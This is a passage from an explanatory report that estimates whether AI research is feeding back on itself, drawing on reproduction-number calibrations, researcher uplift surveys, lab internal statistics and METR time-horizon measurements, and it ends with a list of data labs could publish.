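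His financial forecasts were less accurate. He suggested in 2021 that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. The roughly threefold annual growth in AI companies' revenue covers more than coding, but it suggests that he was right to expect growth and underestimated its pace. He also predicted that rivals would erode the chipmaker Nvidia's large markup and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares had risen far more than those of TSMC, the manufacturer he chose for comparison. In chips, at least, a company kept its lead for years even though competitors had strong reasons to challenge it.

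Progress in mathematics also came sooner than Christiano expected. In a public bet in early 2022, he put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, since he also thought it unlikely. Systems had been improving at competition mathematics for several years, so the result is better evidence of fast progress than of a jump.

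World output has not come close to doubling in four years. The survey of executives mentioned earlier fits Yudkowsky's view of slow adoption. Christiano's test concerns a later stage, so it remains open. Yudkowsky's view is harder to check, because he said in 2021 that he would have no right to be very surprised if coding models stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

A short time gap between labs may also become a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every year, a lab that is seven weeks ahead has a model about 10 per cent more capable than its rival's. If capability doubled every week, the same lead would make its model 128 times as capable.

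## What do measurements show while growth is off its steady path?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the research loop. They multiply three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

The product is a reproduction number like Burtsev's, so growth accelerates without outside help if it is above one.

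For the first term, the return on research effort, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of that effort. Efficiency triples every year, according to a 2024 estimate, and lab staff and AI chips have both grown about threefold a year, so the return is about 1. The last term is 6.5, with capability defined as e raised to the power of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Nobody has measured the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the three terms to multiply to 1. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching models would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

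Recent history suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, or 0.087 on the formula's logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues compare 9 per cent with 15 per cent but don't calculate the product, 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, which is about 0.56.

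A reproduction number of 0.56 is below the threshold, but it would still speed up growth substantially. A gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.56, 0.31, 0.18 and so on, which add up to about 2.3 when the original gain is included. If the number stayed at 0.56, effective compute would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as it would with the same people and chips but no help from AI. Tripling the growth rate would require a reproduction number of only 0.67. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

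In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose". They think various bottlenecks could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid one.

### How much the answer moves

The same formula gives very different results with other published figures. The table varies the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the uplift (how many times more productive AI makes researchers) and keeps everything else as before.

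| Growth of efficiency per year | 1.4-fold uplift | Twofold uplift | Fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3-fold | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The lowest growth rate is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small training runs, and the highest is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Only tenfold growth combined with fourfold uplift passes the threshold.

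Much of the gap between threefold and tenfold may arise because the estimates cover different things. The threefold figure is for pretraining, the main training run, while Ho's tenfold figure covers everything that goes into a model. The wider measure is arguably the right one for a model's capability, but Whitfill and colleagues' estimate on that measure is only 3.5-fold.

We can use the index to check how fast efficiency is growing. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, an elasticity of 6.5 implies a rise of about 17 points a year. With tenfold efficiency growth, it implies 25. Opus 4.8 came out more than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scores 16 points higher, which fits threefold growth much better. But this compares only two models from one company, and their training compute is not public. If compute barely grew between them, tenfold efficiency growth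 would fit too.

Combining tenfold growth with fourfold uplift may also leave AI's help out of the measure of research effort. If researchers became four times as productive between February 2025 and March 2026, while staff and chips kept tripling every year, total research effort was growing about elevenfold a year. Dividing the logarithm of 10 by the logarithm of 11 gives a return just below 1 and a reproduction number of about 0.55. This correction applies only to the extent that Ho's estimate covers the same months.

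Averaging over 16 points could hide a recent rise in the reproduction number. If uplift was only twofold when the index was four points lower, the last four points would have doubled it, and the current reproduction number would be about 1.1 even though the average was 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues do think the response to capability has been increasing.

### What people say AI does for them

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 members of the company's research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate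 how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from how much time they saved. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but the gain in value may be small if the dashboard was never worth days of work. METR's *Featured Research* gives a median self-reported gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times and warns that there are reasons to be sceptical of its size.

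With twofold uplift and tenfold efficiency growth, the reproduction number falls back to about 0.6. But METR's figure isn't simply a correction of Anthropic's, because many of METR's respondents were students, academics or founders, and most presumably used weaker models than Mythos Preview. AI could easily help the staff of a leading lab more than it helps technical workers in general.

The uplift for researchers is also larger than the uplift for research as a whole, because experiments need compute as well. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI multiplies only that third, a fourfold uplift raises research effort by about 60 per cent, and the reproduction number is 0.19 rather than 0.56.

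Experiments could avoid the biases of self-reports, but they have their own problems. A METR trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 found that AI made them less productive. Such a trial requires people to do some of their work without AI. If those who depend on AI most refuse to take part, or withhold the tasks where it helps most, the trial will underestimate the benefit. METR (2026) suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to get more people to comply. It also plans to use questionnaires and records of actual work, such as the roughly 4 per cent of GitHub commits (saved code changes) written by Claude Code.

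### Why dividing growth rates can mislead

The return to research in the calibration is a ratio of two growth rates, which equals λ/β only on a balanced growth path. The reason is clear from the equation for how the growth rate of A changes:

proportional change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth of effort − β × growth of A

On a balanced path, the growth rate of A is constant, so the left side is zero and the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort is λ/β. If effort suddenly starts growing faster, the growth rate of A takes time to catch up, and until it does, the ratio is below λ/β.

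Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so the true return is 1, and effort growth jumps from threefold to tenfold a year. A year later, efficiency is growing about 5.5-fold a year and still speeding up. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency growth is then about 0.74 times effort growth. The table shows this case and two variations, all with a true return of 1.

| Time since the change | Effort growth rises from 3-fold to 10-fold, λ = β = 0.5 | Same rise, λ = β = 0.1 | Effort growth falls from 10-fold to 3-fold, λ = β = 0.5 |
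|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.48 | 2.10 |
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.66 |
| 1 year | 0.74 | 0.53 | 1.43 |
| 3 years | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.11 |

When λ and β are small, the ratio can be badly wrong for years. The last column shows that if growth in compute slowed down, the return to research could appear to be well above one, even though the only change in research was that less new effort was going into it.

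Measurements taken during steady growth give only the ratio of λ to β, but measurements at two times during a transition give two equations, which are enough to find both. Knowing both would help to show how quickly any acceleration would unfold. However, this requires measuring how fast a growth rate is changing, and researchers don't yet agree on the growth rate itself. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the return off the balanced path as future work.

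### OpenAI's hundredfold increase

Research effort may already have jumped. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues infer that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, but they keep the threefold figure because they don't know how much labs spend on each input.

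Their conclusion doesn't follow from the share alone. Suppose a lab's research chips increase from 1,000 to 3,000, while the number running coding agents goes from 1 to 300. The formula for effort weights each input by its cost, and a chip costs the same whichever job it does, so measured compute has only tripled. Measured effort would grow faster only if the lab's total resources did. True effort would also grow faster if the AI running on those chips improved, but a chip count doesn't include that improvement. This omission makes the return look too high, while the delay in catching up makes it look too low, so it's unclear whether the overall estimate is too high or too low.

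OpenAI's figure is more informative about the middle term of the calibration, the response of effort to capability. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, this response equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on inference, where γ measures how much a better AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Estimates from an older Epoch AI study imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3, so one more index point is worth as much as 16 to 35 per cent more copies.

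Reaching the 15 per cent threshold would then require spending about half of all research money on inference if γ is 0.3, or practically all of it if γ is 0.15. Even the 9 per cent estimate would require a share of 29 to 58 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is probably still low. Either the fourfold uplift is too high or γ is too low. The value of γ is not well established, since it combines two studies with different tasks and older models.

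A share that has grown 100-fold can't have started above 1 per cent. If coding inference went from 0.1 to 10 per cent of research spending, for example, the reproduction number calculated this way would have risen from almost zero to between 0.1 and 0.2. This rise is very fast, but it can't last long, because a share of 10 per cent can grow at most tenfold.

### Anthropic's internal evidence

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not quality.

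Even perfect code would not make research eight times as fast, because writing code is only one part of research. Anthropic has found that human review of code has become a bottleneck. In Burtsev's model, this bottleneck would lower operational closure, the share of AI's potential contribution that reaches the next AI model.

Claude has improved most on tasks with a clear score. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic cautions that these numbers depend on how inefficient the original code was and don't represent speed-ups in real training.

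In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

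The evidence on research judgement is weaker than the 64 per cent win rate mentioned earlier suggests. Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, then tested whether Claude's suggestion for the next step was better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. Another Claude model judged both sets. The rise from 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 64 per cent for Mythos Preview is still a sign of progress, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

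Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never developed good research taste, because people could spend their time choosing directions while Claude did the rest. But as in Tadepalli's model, the gains would keep compounding only if people's share of the work kept shrinking.

### Longer tasks and a test that runs out

Among measures made outside the labs, METR's time horizon shows an acceleration most clearly. Anthropic reports that the horizon now doubles about every four months, compared with about seven in the earlier trend. It cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

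The measurements for those three models do not show growth speeding up further. The horizon rose about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, so the doubling time lengthened from less than three months to four. But three points can't establish a slowdown, particularly if Opus 3 was slightly behind the best model of its time. A single change to a faster exponential trend fits them at least as well as continuous acceleration does.

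METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the next models, whose results should have been more informative. It estimated that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. This is only a lower bound, so the true horizon could be 20 hours or 200. Longer tasks would help, but a skilled person needs days or weeks to complete each one for comparison.

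### Speed is a poor test of amplification

Even a clear acceleration in capability would not prove that AI was causing it. Burtsev argues that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that the reproduction number is above one. In his model, extra staff and compute can speed up progress without changing that number.

The reproduction number could also pass one without anybody noticing. With the starting speed and hardening from Burtsev's scenarios and a half-year delay, a reproduction number of 1.1 makes a small extra gain grow by only about 0.8 per cent a year, so it takes almost 90 years to double. Research at twelve times the starting speed would raise the gain's growth rate to about 6.5 per cent a year, still far too slow to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in AI progress.

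Burtsev suggests looking instead at whether each improvement in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next. This requires comparing successive development cycles and separating AI's contribution from that of extra people and compute. A benchmark score can't separate these contributions because it reflects all of them together.

A rising growth rate is also not enough to show that a singularity is coming, as Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continues, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It increases about 1,300-fold in the first year and 3 trillion-fold in two years, but there is no singularity because it is finite at every date.

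Slowing growth does not rule out a later singularity. Suppose A starts at 1 and increases by A^0.5 per year until it reaches 100. Its percentage growth rate falls from 100 to 10 per cent over 18 years, and anyone measuring the growth exponent would find 0.5. If the exponent then changed to 1.5, perhaps because AI took over the remaining human tasks, and growth continued from 10 per cent, A would become infinite 20 years later. With the exponents in the opposite order, growth would accelerate at first but never reach a singularity.

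Measurements over a limited range therefore can't settle whether an explosion is coming, but they can still help forecast the next few years. For the longer run, Ord recommends also tracking how the growth exponent changes and how far the generation time could fall.

### What labs could publish

AI companies already have or could collect many of the missing numbers. The table combines requests from Cunningham and colleagues with quantities that Burtsev and Ord want to measure.

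| Quantity | What is public | What labs could add |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year | Training compute of models since 2024, and efficiency at several scales |
| Research effort | Estimates of total staff and compute | Numbers of researchers and engineers by seniority, and total research spending over time |
| Inference used for research | Almost nothing | Spending by type of research over time |
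| Effect of more capable AI | Mostly self-reported uplift | Randomised comparisons of newer and older models |
| AI's own research | Mostly benchmark results | Returns to spending on AI, human and mixed teams, and the share of technical advances that AI produces |
| The feedback loop itself | Release dates and a few training times | Generation times, and the share of AI's contributions that reach the next model |

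Spending figures would need a price index. Researchers' pay and the price of compute move very differently, and no standard index covers both. If computation per dollar rises 1.35-fold in a year, a lab that doubles its spending on compute gets 2.7 times as much computation. A lab could publish an index of its own research costs without revealing what it pays for each input.

A randomised comparison would be the most direct way to measure the middle term of the calibration. A lab could give a new model to a random half of its teams and leave the rest on the old one for a few weeks. If the two models differed by only one index point, an effect of 9 per cent would be hard to distinguish from one of 15 per cent. If they differed by four points, those effects would compound to 41 and 75 per cent, which are easier to tell apart. The drawback is that half of the lab's researchers would have to work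 without its best model for those weeks.
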